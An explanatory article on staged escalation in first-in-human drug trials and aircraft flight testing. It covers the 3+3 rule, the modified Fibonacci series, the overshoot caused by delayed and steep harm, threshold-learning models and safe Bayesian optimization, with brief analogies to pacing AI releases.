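# Step size, dosing intervals and waiting for delayed effects in staged escalation

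## How staged escalation works

In staged escalation, testers raise a hazardous variable step by step and check for harm before each further step. Drug developers use it to find out how much of a new medicine a person can take, and flight test teams use it to find out how fast and how high a new aircraft can safely fly. Both first estimate where danger begins, drug developers from tests on animals and human cells, and flight test teams from wind tunnels and computer models. Because the estimate may be wrong, and the error could kill a volunteer or a pilot, testers start well below it and work upwards.

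AI developers cannot fully predict what a more capable model will do once many people use it, so they too must decide how much more capable each release should be and how long to watch it before the next one. Some harms may appear only after the next model is out.

### One cycle

Testers begin by exposing a few people, or a single aircraft, to one level of the hazard. They watch for a set time, the observation window, and then review the results against criteria they wrote before the test began. They then decide whether to go up, repeat the level, go down or stop. It makes sense to repeat a level when the result is ambiguous and a few more exposures might settle it, and to go down when the level was too high but a lower one may still be usable.

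Investigators in *TRUE-1*, a trial of the drug unithiol as a snakebite treatment, planned to give healthy Kenyan adults single oral doses of 300, 900, 1,200 and 1,500 mg, with eight people at each dose level. Under the protocol, a safety monitoring board may repeat a dose, choose a smaller increase or drop below the previous level after each review. The board needs approval from the trial's sponsor and from the ethics and regulatory committees to go above 1,500 mg.

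### A first-in-human trial

A first-in-human trial gives a new drug to people for the first time. The participants are often healthy volunteers, who get no medical benefit, so investigators aim to avoid any serious harm. The main reference in Europe is the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017), which covers the trial from the first dose to the last.

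Sponsors can estimate a starting dose in two main ways. They can find the highest exposure that caused no observed adverse effects in animals and convert it to a human equivalent, or they can estimate the smallest dose likely to have any biological effect in a person. They then usually apply a safety factor, which reduces the dose further to allow for factors such as the novelty of the drug and doubts about the animal model. For healthy volunteers, the agency expects the first dose to fall below the pharmacologically active range unless the sponsor has a robust scientific reason to go higher.

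Toxicology studies and studies of a drug's activity can lead to very different starting doses. In the trial reported in *Safety and pharmacokinetics of GB1211, an oral galectin-3 inhibitor*, toxicology studies in mice and dogs gave a maximum starting dose of 162 mg, while a study of the drug's activity in mice gave 9.6 mg, about 17 times lower. The investigators chose 5 mg, roughly half the lower figure, and did not expect it to have any effect. They then tested 20, 50, 100 and 200 mg, with six people on the drug and two on placebo at each level.

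In this first part of a trial, called the single ascending dose part, each cohort receives one dose and later cohorts receive larger ones. *Phase I dose-ascending, safety, and pharmacokinetics study of APC148* describes a recent example, conducted in Sweden between September 2024 and March 2025. APC148 blocks an enzyme that some bacteria use to destroy antibiotics. The investigators infused single doses of 50, 150, 300, 450, 650 and 760 mg into successive cohorts. In each cohort, they treated one person with the drug and one with placebo before the rest (sentinel dosing). Before each increase, a committee reviewed safety and pharmacokinetics (how the drug's concentration in the body changed over time). The step ratio, which is the new dose divided by the previous one, fell from 3 at the first increase to 1.44 at the fourth. It was only 1.17 at the last increase because one participant at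 650 mg had come close to the maximum exposure that the investigators had estimated for the trial.

That maximum is a standard part of the design. The European Medicines Agency asks sponsors to fix a maximum expected exposure for each part of a trial before it starts, generally as a drug concentration in the blood, because the same dose can produce quite different concentrations in two people. For the same reason, the agency wants reviewers to compare the limit with the highest exposure in any individual rather than the cohort's average.

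Investigators also need rules for stopping early. For healthy volunteers, the agency's minimum is to stop after one serious adverse reaction, or after severe but non-serious reactions in two people in the same cohort. "Serious" refers to the outcome, such as death or admission to hospital, and "severe" to the intensity of the symptom. A reaction counts if the drug is a possible cause. If a dose triggers a rule against escalation, investigators may not test that dose again, but the protocol can let them test a lower or intermediate one.

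In the multiple ascending dose part, each cohort takes repeated doses, and later cohorts take higher ones. Repeated dosing adds the risk that the drug will accumulate in the body. Suppose that the amount of a drug in the body halves every 24 hours and that participants take it once a day. Just after the second dose, the body holds 1.5 times a single dose; after the third, it holds 1.75 times; and the total climbs towards twice a single dose. The European Medicines Agency therefore expects single doses to have covered the exposure that repeated dosing will produce. In this example, a team whose highest single dose was 200 mg would begin daily dosing at 100 mg or less. The agency allows higher exposures if participants develop a tolerance to the side effects, provided that the protocol provided for this in advance and the exposure stays under the maximum.

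### The 3+3 rule in cancer trials

In early trials of cancer drugs, investigators look for the maximum tolerated dose, the highest dose at which the rate of unacceptable side effects stays below a set limit. They do this because the participants are typically patients whose cancers have progressed despite standard treatment, and because many of the drugs are toxic at any dose likely to help. The European Medicines Agency considers it inappropriate to seek this dose in healthy volunteers.

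Each trial defines in advance which side effects count as dose-limiting toxicities. In *A Phase I study of pazopanib in combination with gemcitabine*, the list included a platelet count below 25,000, a doubling of creatinine (a sign of failing kidneys), vomiting that supportive treatment could not control, and side effects that delayed treatment by more than three weeks. Fatigue did not count, no matter how severe it was. The investigators considered only side effects that occurred in the first cycle of treatment.

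Investigators most often escalate by the "3+3" rule, which *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer* traces to a clinical pharmacology course in Brussels in 1972. Three patients start treatment at the same dose, one at a time and at least seven days apart. What happens next depends on how many of them have a dose-limiting toxicity:

| Patients with a dose-limiting toxicity | Decision |
|---|---|
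| 0 of 3 | Go up: treat three new patients at the next dose |
| 1 of 3 | Treat three more patients at the same dose |
| 1 of 6, after adding three | Go up |
| 2 or more, among either 3 or 6 | Stop, and take the dose below as the maximum tolerated dose |

Investigators fix the dose levels before the trial, often with steps that shrink as the dose rises, loosely following a Fibonacci series. They need no statistics to apply the rule during the trial, which probably helps explain why it has lasted. Almost four decades after the Brussels course, *Dose Escalation Methods in Phase I Cancer Clinical Trials* (Le Tourneau, Lee and Siu, 2009) still called it the prevailing method and described it as safe and easy to implement.

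It is also a blunt instrument. If every patient at a given dose has the same probability *p* of a dose-limiting toxicity, the chance that the trial will go up from that dose is

(1 − *p*)³ + 3*p*(1 − *p*)² × (1 − *p*)³.

The first term is the chance that none of the first three patients has a toxicity. The second is the chance that exactly one does and that none of the next three do. The trial escalates about 91% of the time when the true toxicity rate is 10%, about half the time at 30%, which is near the top of the range that most trials accept, and still about 17% of the time at 50%. No rule could do much better, because three or six patients are too few to estimate the rate of harm precisely.

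"Maximum tolerated dose" has two meanings in these trials, as Le Tourneau and colleagues point out. American investigators use it for the highest dose at which no more than 33% of patients have a dose-limiting toxicity. Investigators in Europe and Japan have used it for the lowest dose at which at least 33% do, which is a dose that patients do not tolerate. The two groups still tend to recommend the same dose for the next phase of testing, because the Europeans and Japanese recommend the dose one level below their maximum.

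### A flight test build-up

Flight test teams call their version of staged escalation a "build-up", and they call clearing an aircraft for more speeds and altitudes "envelope expansion". The X-59, an experimental jet that Lockheed Martin built for NASA to fly faster than sound without a loud sonic boom, went through envelope expansion in 2026.

The aircraft first flew in October 2025. Mechanics then took out the engine, part of the tail and more than 70 panels for inspection, and put everything back. For the second flight, NASA (2026) planned to first repeat a condition the aircraft had already flown, about 230 mph at 12,000 feet, and run functional checks there. The pilot would go on to 260 mph at 20,000 feet, a step ratio of 1.13 in speed, only after those checks. If a problem appears at a condition where the aircraft previously flew well, the maintenance is a more likely cause than the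 speed.

The pilot landed before getting that far, nine minutes into the flight on 20 March 2026, because a warning had appeared in the cockpit a few minutes after takeoff. NASA (2026) later established that someone had installed the indicator's instrumentation incorrectly and that nothing else was wrong. The team had still followed its procedure correctly, since a pilot in the air cannot be certain whether a warning is false. According to Aviation Week, the aircraft flew again only six days later, on 26 March, and reached 20,000 feet the next day.

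Progress after that was fast. Lockheed Martin's *X-59 is Soaring Through Envelope Expansion* (2026) reports that by 28 April the aircraft had made nine flights and reached about 43,000 feet and Mach 0.95, or 95% of the speed of sound. In June it flew at Mach 1.1 and, within days, at Mach 1.4 and 55,000 feet, the conditions NASA had designed it for (NASA, 2026). The team planned to clear the aircraft to Mach 1.5 and 60,000 feet so that later flights at Mach 1.4 would have some margin. A cockpit image that NASA (2026) published in October shows Mach 1.53.

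Between flights, pilots, engineers and maintenance staff review the data and compare them with predictions. NASA (2026) reported that predictions closely matched measurements of the forces on the airframe and of how near the aircraft was to becoming unstable. If measurements differ from predictions at one speed, engineers have reason to distrust the prediction for the next speed before anything has gone wrong. Hashii and Thompson, in *Best Practices for Training the Structures Flight Test Engineer*, describe control-room staff who check during the flight that the aircraft stays within its limits and predict its behaviour at the next test point (a planned combination of flight conditions). Prediction matters a great deal for flutter, a self-feeding vibration that can destroy an airframe in seconds. Hashii and Thompson also mention planned "stop and consider" points, for instance between tests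 at 80% and 100% of the design load limit.

In *Deconstructing Myths about the Build-up Approach* (2021), the US Navy test pilot Allan Jespersen argues that a build-up should go from lower to higher perceived risk, which does not always mean from slow to fast. His examples include the T-38C, a jet trainer whose engines can flame out at high altitude if the pilot moves the throttle carelessly at low speed, so starting with the faster test points may be safer. Drug trials rarely face this problem, since investigators can generally assume that a lower dose is less dangerous.

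### What planners set and what they assume

Planners of both clinical trials and flight tests set the size of the step, the interval between exposures and the length of the observation window. The last two are easy to confuse. In a 3+3 trial, the interval between patients may be seven days, while the window is the whole first cycle of treatment. If a cycle lasts 28 days and patients start on days 0, 7 and 14, the third patient's window closes on day 42. Each dose level then takes at least six weeks, even if nobody falls ill and every patient enrols on time.

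Staged escalation protects people only if two assumptions hold. Harm must grow gradually enough that milder or rarer problems appear at a level below the one that does serious damage, and each step must be small enough not to skip the levels where these warnings appear. The European Medicines Agency therefore tells sponsors to consider how steeply toxicity rises with dose, and how reliably staff can detect a problem before it becomes serious or irreversible. The 3+3 rule assumes only that toxicity increases with dose, so whoever chooses the dose levels has to judge how steeply it does.

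Staged escalation also assumes that harm appears within the observation window, which may often be untrue in cancer trials. Le Tourneau and colleagues observe that most early trials capture delayed and cumulative toxicity poorly because patients with advanced cancer seldom stay in them for long. The European Medicines Agency gives the example of a trial in which investigators choose the next dose from 48 hours of safety data, and a participant has a significant reaction on day seven. By then the next cohort may already have received a higher dose.

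## How steepness and delay limit a safe pace

The damage from a late reaction depends on how steeply harm rises with the dose and how many steps the investigators take before the first sign of trouble. Both effects are simple to calculate and can be much larger than the size of a single step suggests.

### Steepness

In a common dose-response model, the odds of harm are proportional to the dose raised to a power *h*. The odds are the chance that harm happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a risk of 5% means odds of 5 to 95, or about 0.053. The exponent, which pharmacologists call the Hill coefficient, sets the steepness of the response. Multiplying the dose by a step ratio *r* multiplies the odds of harm by *r*^*h*.

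Suppose that the current dose harms 5% of people. The risk at the next dose would be:

| Steepness | After a 33% increase | After a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| *h* = 2 | 9% | 17% |
| *h* = 6 | 23% | 77% |

The 3+3 rule would almost always stop a trial at a dose with a 77% risk of dose-limiting toxicity, but by then an average of more than two of the first three patients would have had one. Stopping rules protect the people who would have received the next dose, so the size of the step is the only protection for those who receive the current dose.

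Investigators can also calculate the largest acceptable step ratio from the risk they will accept. If the risk is 5% at the current dose and they will accept at most 20% at the next, the odds can increase at most 4.75-fold, and the largest acceptable step ratio is the *h*th root of 4.75. This is 2.2 when the steepness *h* is 2, but only 1.3 when *h* is 6.

The trouble is that investigators rarely know *h* for a new drug in humans, and the early cohorts tell them little about it. Take a drug with *h* = 6 and a starting dose that harms one person in a thousand. One doubling brings the risk to 6%, and a second brings it to 80%. Six people taking the middle dose would all be fine about 69% of the time, so the investigators would probably go up with a clean record and then harm most of the next cohort. With *h* = 2, the same two doublings would raise the risk only to 1.6%. The two drugs would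 usually look identical until the last step. (A steep response is one suspected factor in the 2016 French trial of BIA 10-2474, in which a volunteer died.)

This is a good reason to make steps smaller as the dose rises, as in the APC148 trial. A large step is fairly safe when the risk is tiny, but much less safe near the harmful range. This is also a reason to measure steps in blood concentration, because doubling the dose may triple the concentration if the body is already clearing the drug almost as fast as it can. If harm follows the concentration, even a modest *h* of 2 would then raise the risk from 5% to 32%, rather than to the 17% expected if the concentration only doubled.

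### Delay

Now suppose that testers have just reached a harmful level without knowing it. The first detectable sign will appear after an onset lag *L*, and in the meantime they raise the level by a ratio *r* at every interval *T*. They will take about *L*/*T* further steps before they see anything, so the overshoot, which is how far they have gone past the harmful level by then, is roughly

*r*^(*L*/*T*).

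Because nobody takes a fraction of a step, the exact exponent is *L*/*T* rounded down. With a lag of just over four weeks, four possible schedules compare as follows:

| Step ratio | Interval | Further steps before the first sign | Level reached, relative to the first harmful one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 weeks | 2 | 4 times |
| 1.41 | 1 week | 4 | 4 times |
| 1.41 | 2 weeks | 2 | 2 times |
| 2 | 5 weeks | 0 | the same |

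The top two schedules both double the level every two weeks, and both overshoot fourfold. Taking smaller steps proportionally more often therefore gives no protection against delayed harm. It may even do more harm, because five cohorts will have received a harmful dose under the weekly schedule, compared with three under the fortnightly one. How far the level climbs during one onset lag is a better guide to the risk of delayed harm than the size of each step, even though 41% increases look more cautious than doublings.

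Smaller steps still help with harm that appears at once, and they land closer to the threshold when they first cross it. But if the lag is the main worry, taking one step and waiting out the whole lag is better than spreading the same increase over many small steps. A team that doubles the level every five weeks takes no further step between reaching a harmful level and seeing the first sign of harm. A team that adds 15% every week climbs at about the same average pace, but is about 75% above the first harmful level by the time the sign appears. The doubling may itself land well past the threshold, however, so this approach works only if the response is shallow enough to allow a doubling.

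Steepness and delay also compound. A fourfold overshoot from a level with a 5% risk raises the risk to 46% if the steepness *h* is 2, and to more than 99% if *h* is 6. In general, the overshoot multiplies the odds of harm by *r*^(*hL*/*T*), so doubling the lag *L* raises the odds as much as doubling the steepness.

Testers can lower the exponent by waiting longer between steps or by finding an earlier sign of harm. If a blood test reveals organ damage after just over two weeks instead of four, a team that doubles the dose every two weeks will overshoot twofold instead of fourfold. Flight test teams can monitor damping, which often falls as an aircraft approaches flutter. The lag is harder to shorten for AI models because it depends partly on how quickly people adopt a new model.

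The reasoning so far assumes that waiting is harmless, which is nearly true between single-dose cohorts, when nobody is taking the drug, but less true of a technology that stays in use. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a model of how fast to develop AI, separates "step hazard", which builds up with each unit of capability gained, from "state hazard", which builds up with each month spent at a given level. A state hazard of 1% a month gives about an 11% chance of catastrophe over a year. Going more slowly spreads the same gains over more months, so it exposes people to more state hazard. Slowing down is worthwhile only if developers use the extra time to learn something or to build protections, the two benefits of delay that *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) considers.

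### Searching for an unknown threshold

Economists have studied a related problem in climate policy, where warming past some unknown temperature may change the climate system abruptly and irreversibly. *Watch Your Step* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014) models a policymaker who learns where this threshold lies by watching how the climate responds in each period. In the simulations, the possibility of tipping raised the optimal carbon tax by an amount that grew over time, and lowered optimal peak warming by up to 0.5°C.

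Learning in this kind of model is instant. If the world reaches a new temperature and nothing happens, the policymaker knows that the threshold lies higher. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 10 on some scale. Each unit passed safely then raises the chance that the next one crosses the threshold. Once the policymaker has reached 4 safely, the threshold must lie between 4 and 10, so the chance that the next unit crosses it is one in six. At 8, the chance is one in two.

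Pace does not affect the chance of crossing the threshold in this example. The chance of hitting it somewhere between 4 and 6 is one in three, whether the policymaker gets there in one step or twenty, this year or over a century. The choice that matters is where to stop, and the right place is where the gain from one more unit no longer outweighs the risk of a catastrophe multiplied by the harm it would do. After stopping there, the policymaker has no reason to retreat for fear of the threshold, because the current level is certainly safe.

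That certainty disappears when harm can be delayed. In *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, Liski and Salanié (2026) argue that instant learning fits most real cases badly. In their model, a planner controls a stock, such as the amount of carbon dioxide in the air or the number of people with an infection. If the stock exceeds an unknown threshold, it triggers a catastrophe, but the planner never observes the trigger and the catastrophe occurs only after a random delay. Liski and Salanié compare this to skating on thin ice, which cracks before it breaks. The damage depends on how far the skater is from the shore when the ice breaks.

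They define the "legacy of the past" as the probability that past increases have already triggered a catastrophe, given that none has occurred so far. For a single increase that had a probability *F* of crossing the threshold, the legacy after a time *t* is

*F*e^(−*t*/*m*) / (1 − *F* + *F*e^(−*t*/*m*)),

where *m* is the average delay. If *F* is 20% and the average delay is four weeks, the legacy falls to about 8% after four uneventful weeks, 3% after eight and 1% after twelve. A planner who makes another increase in the fourth week adds its risk to the 8% still pending. Two planners at the same level can therefore be in quite different positions, and the one who got there faster is in more danger. This is the overshoot problem again, expressed as a probability.

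The best policy depends on the level at which the planner would stop if certain that nothing had been triggered yet, and on the level the planner would want if certain that a catastrophe was on its way. Liski and Salanié prove a different theorem for each ordering of these two levels.

If the "nothing triggered" level is the lower of the two, the planner raises the stock steadily and stops somewhere between them. At the stopping point,

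gain = *d* × [(1 − *π*) × *k* × *D* + *π* × *D*′].

The left side is the benefit of a slightly higher stock. On the right, *π* is the legacy, *k* is the chance per unit of crossing the threshold now, *D* is the damage from a catastrophe, *D*′ is the extra damage per additional unit of stock when the catastrophe comes, and *d* is the discount for the damage being in the future. A higher legacy shifts weight from the risk of causing a catastrophe to the risk of making a pending one worse. If a higher stock would hardly make it worse, the planner has less reason to hold back and raises the stock further the more likely it is that a catastrophe is already coming, which Liski and Salanié call fatalism.

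One example is a simulated pandemic that may overwhelm the health system, with a planner who highly values economic activity. Infections start at 32, and the benchmarks are 50 and 110. The planner lets infections rise before stopping them, and stops them closer to 110 when a collapse is more likely to be already under way.

The second theorem covers the opposite ordering, which arises when damage grows sharply with the stock. Here a high legacy makes the planner more careful. In a simulation with a planner who puts more weight on preventing deaths, infections start at 230. The planner imposes a complete lockdown while the legacy falls, then gradually lets infections return to 230 but no higher. A higher initial legacy lengthens the lockdown but doesn't change the final level.

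This second case is closer to dose escalation, since a higher dose usually makes a reaction worse. It gives a formal reason to lower or hold the dose for a while after a rapid climb, even if nobody is ill yet, and then resume raising it. But neither model fits a drug trial well enough to set its schedule.

The models differ most from a trial in what a period without harm shows. Both models have one threshold, so a level that has caused no catastrophe for long enough is safe. In a trial, each participant has a different threshold, so a dose that six people tolerated may still harm the seventh. Even if none of the six ever reacts, the true risk could be as high as 39% at the usual 95% confidence level. The models become more realistic as the response gets steeper, because a high *h* means that people's thresholds lie close together. Aircraft fit the models better, since a given airframe in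 a given condition has something much more like a single flutter speed.

The delay is also unrealistic. Liski and Salanié assume, for tractability, that a triggered catastrophe has the same chance of occurring each week until it occurs. Even a short wait is then informative. With an average delay of four weeks, three quiet weeks cut a 20% legacy to 11%. But if a drug always takes four weeks to cause detectable damage, the legacy is still 20% after three quiet weeks. Drug reactions can fall anywhere between these extremes. The delay in the model also does not depend on how far the planner has gone past the threshold, whereas a large overdose may well cause symptoms sooner.

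Trial investigators also have some advantages over the planner. They often see mild symptoms or abnormal blood tests before anything serious happens, and they can usually stop, treat the participant and continue at a lower dose. The planner sees nothing until the catastrophe, which ends the planning problem. But the planner can reduce the damage by lowering the stock, while investigators cannot take back a dose that someone has already swallowed.

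Finally, the planner weighs the benefits of a higher level against the harm. Healthy volunteers get no medical benefit from a higher dose, so no ethics committee would accept the fatalist's argument that investigators may as well continue because earlier cohorts have probably already been harmed.

### Choosing steps from an assumed slope

Economists' models show where to stop but help little in choosing the size of each step. Engineers have algorithms for this, since they often need to tune a machine by trial and error without ever trying a setting that would damage it. One widely used method is SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*.

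SafeOpt starts from at least one setting that the user knows to be safe. After each trial, it updates a statistical model of how the score varies with the setting, including a cautious lower estimate of the score at each one. The user also supplies a safety threshold and a bound on the slope, meaning the most that the score can change per unit of distance between settings. The algorithm may try a new setting only if

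lower estimate at a safe setting − slope bound × distance ≥ safety threshold.

Suppose the score at the current setting is at least 8, the safety threshold is 5, and the score falls by at most 2 per unit. The largest allowable step is then (8 − 5) / 2 = 1.5 units. If the score at the new setting is at least 7, the next step can be at most 1 unit. Steps shrink as the safety margin shrinks, so no one has to fix a schedule in advance. Repeating a setting reduces uncertainty about its score, which may raise the lower estimate enough to allow a longer step.

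If its assumptions hold, SafeOpt will, with a high probability set by the user, try only safe settings and find one close to the best it can safely reach. It may never reach the best setting overall, because an unsafe region could lie in between. In one test, Sui and colleagues ran it on measurements already recorded from 351 electrical stimulations of rats with spinal cord injuries, where a bad choice of electrodes can be painful. SafeOpt explored much of the safely reachable range, whereas a standard algorithm without the safety rule soon picked unsafe configurations.

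The guarantee holds only if the true slope is within the assumed bound. If the slope in the example is 4 instead of 2, the first step of 1.5 units could take the score from 8 to 2, far below the threshold. But if the user cautiously assumes a slope of 20, the first step can be only 0.15 units.

SafeOpt also requires a bound on a more abstract measure of how much the score can vary. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, tested what happens when this second bound is wrong. They generated 100 artificial functions for which the correct bound was 10, and ran the algorithm 10,000 times on each, with 20 trials per run and a correct slope bound throughout.

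| Assumed bound (correct value: 10) | Runs that never got started | Runs with an unsafe trial | Unsafe runs on the worst function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 3% | 0.9% | 13% |
| 10 | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 68% | 0% | 0% |

A bound that is too low looks harmless on average but is dangerous for some functions, and a user facing a single unknown function cannot tell whether it is one of them. A bound that is too high is safe but often useless. Even the correct bound left almost a third of the runs stuck at the start, which is a fairly serious drawback of the guarantee.

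To avoid this drawback, most practical applications replace the calculated margin of uncertainty with a fixed number, typically a multiplier of 2 or 3, according to *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026). This often voids the guarantee, although it may still produce cautious behaviour. In experiments by Fiedler and colleagues, a multiplier of 2 led to unsafe trials in 4% of runs, and in 29% of runs for the worst function.

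Fiedler and colleagues propose basing safety only on the slope bound and a limit on measurement error, both of which an engineer can at least interpret. Their version had no unsafe trials and almost always got started. But they calculated the slope from the functions themselves and added 10%, which is impossible when the function is unknown. In *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control*, Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to a real test car, changing its automatic steering settings after each lap. The car never left the track or broke any other safety limit. They suggest getting the slope bound from simulations or a sensitivity analysis, which is reasonable because cars are well enough understood.

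*Combining Bayesian Optimization and Lipschitz Optimization* (2018) points out that an estimate of the maximum slope based on the steepest slope between points already tried may be far too low, but never too high. For the drug with *h* = 6, the risk rises by about 6 percentage points per unit of the starting dose between the first dose and its double, and by about 37 points per unit over the next doubling. Even investigators who knew the exact risk at the first two doses would have underestimated the next slope by a factor of about six if they had extrapolated from those doses.

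SafeOpt also does not account for delay. It treats the score from each trial as complete before it chooses the next setting. If part of the harm takes four weeks to appear and the trials are a week apart, every recent score is too good, and the algorithm will go further based on those scores. A correct slope bound would not help, because the algorithm would still measure the step from a score that is wrong.

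## Sequences of dose steps

Most investigators take dose steps from a conventional sequence or pick round numbers, then adjust them as results come in. Few calculate the steps from an assumed slope. In cancer trials the best-known sequence is the modified Fibonacci series, which starts with a doubling and continues with smaller and smaller percentage increases.

### The modified Fibonacci series

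The Fibonacci numbers run 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on, each the sum of the two before it. In 1967 the statistician Marvin Schneiderman suggested in *Mouse to Man* using them to work up to an effective dose from below. Existing statistical methods found a dose by going above and below it, but he considered overshooting unethical in people. Someone else had proposed doubling the distance from the starting dose at each step, but many physicians thought this too likely to end in a jump to a very toxic dose.

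Schneiderman borrowed his alternative from a search method by the mathematician Richard Bellman. Investigators would choose a starting dose, a maximum dose and a number of steps, then space the doses in proportion to the gaps between Fibonacci numbers, with the largest gap first. Suppose they want five steps from 10 mg to 130 mg. The gaps between 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 13 are 1, 1, 2, 3 and 5. Scaled to the 120 mg range and taken in reverse, these gaps give doses of 10, 60, 90, 110, 120 and 130 mg.

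He had not seen this in any published account of dose finding, and he saw a problem with it. If nobody has any toxicity at 130 mg, the investigators need a new maximum. A second search, from 130 to 250 mg, would begin with a jump of 50 mg, five times the last step of the first search, which is hard to justify in a method meant to be cautious. He also knew of no guide to how many steps to take.

The modified series that cancer investigators were using by the early 1970s has no maximum dose, and its steps are percentages. Simon, Freidlin and colleagues, in *Accelerated Titration Designs for Phase I Clinical Trials in Oncology* (1997), give them as 100%, 67%, 50% and 40%, followed by 33% for every later step. Rubinstein and Simon, in *Phase I Clinical Trial Design*, credit these increments to Schneiderman, but his description of the search contains no percentages, and his steps shrink in milligrams.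 In the modified series, the percentage shrinks but the increases in milligrams grow, so a trial that starts at 10 mg adds 10 mg at the first step and about 41 mg at the seventh.

The percentages don't follow the Fibonacci sequence either. The ratio between successive Fibonacci numbers settles at about 1.62, so a trial that followed the sequence would keep raising the dose by about 62% at each step. The increases of 100, 67, 50, 40 and 33% are the fractions 2/2, 2/3, 2/4, 2/5 and 2/6, which happen to be the increases between the successive triangular numbers 3, 6, 10, 15, 21 and 28.

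Descriptions of the series also vary. Le Tourneau and colleagues put the later steps at 30–35%. Penel and Kramar (2012), in *What does a modified-Fibonacci dose-escalation actually correspond to?*, leave out the 40% step and go straight from 50% to 33%. They also collected the doses from 81 trials that had used the series. With a starting dose of 1, the first eight doses compare as follows:

| Dose level | Fibonacci numbers | Simon and colleagues' series | Without the 40% step | Median in the 81 trials |
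|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 5 | 8 | 7 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| 6 | 13 | 9.3 | 8.9 | 7.8 |
| 7 | 21 | 12.4 | 11.9 | 11.9 |
| 8 | 34 | 16.6 | 15.8 | 15.8 |

Leaving out the 40% step lowers every later dose by only 5%. By the eighth level, the true Fibonacci dose is about twice the modified one.

### What trials did under that name

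Penel and Kramar started from 327 early cancer trials that five oncology journals published between 1997 and 2008. Just under 200 of these tested a single drug, and 92 of those used a modified Fibonacci series, which made it the most common way of setting doses. In the 81 trials whose doses they analysed, the median step ratios were 2.00, then 1.50, then 1.33 four times in a row, and between 1.24 and 1.35 after that. (The median doses in the table rise faster than this in places because fewer trials reached each higher level.)

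The first four median doses are 1, 2, 3 and 4 times the starting dose, which investigators get by adding the starting dose again at each step, a simpler pattern than the name suggests. Only 43 of the 81 trials reached a sixth dose level, where the 33% steps begin in Simon and colleagues' version.

The trials also varied widely around the medians. Penel and Kramar give a range of 0.80 to 2.08 for the step ratios, although their own table includes a trial whose second dose was ten times its first. Three trials reached the twelfth level, where doses ranged from 36 to 2,048 times the starting dose. Eleven doublings give exactly 2,048, so at least one trial seems to have doubled the dose at every step, even though the name of its escalation scheme implies increases of a third.

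Some investigators use "modified Fibonacci" to mean something other than a sequence of dose steps. In *A Population-Based Clinical Trial of Irinotecan and Carboplatin*, "the method of modified Fibonacci" means the 3+3 rule. That rule determines when to raise the dose but not by how much, so a trial can follow it and double the dose at every escalation.

Penel and Kramar, citing a 2006 letter by G. A. Omura, conclude that investigators should drop the term "modified Fibonacci" and list the actual doses. This is good advice, because readers can't tell from the name alone whether the sixth dose was 8 or 32 times the first.

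### Other ways to choose the next dose

The simplest alternative is to add the same amount each time. *Guidelines for preclinical and early phase clinical assessment of novel radiosensitisers* considers dose levels such as 100, 200 and 300 mg appropriate for many drugs that make tumours more vulnerable to radiation, especially if investigators already know the drug well. It describes doubling the dose as risky for patients having radiotherapy meant to cure them, because a severe side effect could reduce the chance of controlling the tumour. Equal steps also make the ratio between doses shrink without any special series. Going from 100 to 500 mg in steps of 100 mg gives ratios of 2, 1.5, 1.33 and 1.25.

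Doubling and half-log steps both require only a starting dose. A half-log step multiplies the dose by the square root of 10, or about 3.16, so two steps make a tenfold increase. Investigators usually round the doses to 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100. Half-log steps suit a drug whose starting dose is far below any expected effect. Raising a dose 100-fold takes four half-log steps, seven doublings or 14 steps of Simon and colleagues' series.

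Investigators rarely keep up such large steps to the end. The snakebite trial in Kenya, for example, planned to triple the first dose, then raise the dose by a third and then by a quarter.

#### Steps guided by blood levels

Some investigators set the size of each dose step by how far the drug's concentration in the blood is from a target. Simon and colleagues describe a version in which the target is the total exposure, meaning concentration added up over time, at the dose that kills 10% of mice. Suppose this exposure is 40 units and the starting dose gives patients 2 units. Their exposure is then one-twentieth of the target, so the investigators can double the dose several times. Once patients reach 30 units, the investigators should take small steps.

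This approach uses more information about the drug than a fixed series does, but it assumes more. Laboratory staff need a sensitive test for the active drug and must return results before the next cohort starts. People and mice must be about equally sensitive to a given exposure. Le Tourneau and colleagues add that differences between patients can interfere, since the same dose may put one patient near the target and leave another well below it. Only 4 of the 198 single-drug trials in Penel and Kramar's breakdown used this approach.

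Planned steps can also be combined with less formal adjustments. *Clinical aspects of a phase I trial of 5,6-dimethylxanthenone-4-acetic acid (DMXAA)* describes a trial with planned modified Fibonacci steps for a drug that attacks tumour blood vessels. The protocol let investigators change the steps based on blood levels and their clinical judgement, and an amendment let them also use results from a parallel British trial.

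#### Steps chosen by a model

In a model-based trial, investigators begin with a curve relating the dose to the probability of a dose-limiting toxicity, and update it after each patient or cohort. In the original version, the continual reassessment method, every patient receives the current best estimate of the maximum tolerated dose. Rubinstein and Simon give an example of a curve with one unknown, *α*:

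probability of toxicity = e^(3 + *αx*) / (1 + e^(3 + *αx*)).

Here *x* is a negative number that represents the dose level and rises toward zero as the dose increases. The investigators choose its values so that the model gives the risks they expect when *α* = 1. At the level where *x* is −4.3, the risk is 21% if *α* is 1, 3% if *α* is 1.5 and 70% if *α* is 0.5. Before the trial, *α* has an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so it has a 39% chance of being below 0.5. A dose that the investigators expect to be about right therefore has a 39% chance of causing dose-limiting toxicity in at least 70% of patients.

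Treating the first patient at the estimated maximum is therefore risky. According to Rubinstein and Simon, simulations by Korn and colleagues showed that the original method was much more likely than the standard design to treat patients above the maximum tolerated dose, sometimes by two levels or more. Other statisticians then proposed limits. Goodman and colleagues suggested beginning at the usual low starting dose and rising at most one level at a time. Babb and colleagues suggested choosing a dose with a 25% chance of exceeding the maximum tolerated dose, compared with about 50% in the original method. Potter suggested raising the dose in 50% steps until the first dose-limiting toxicity, and only then fitting a curve.

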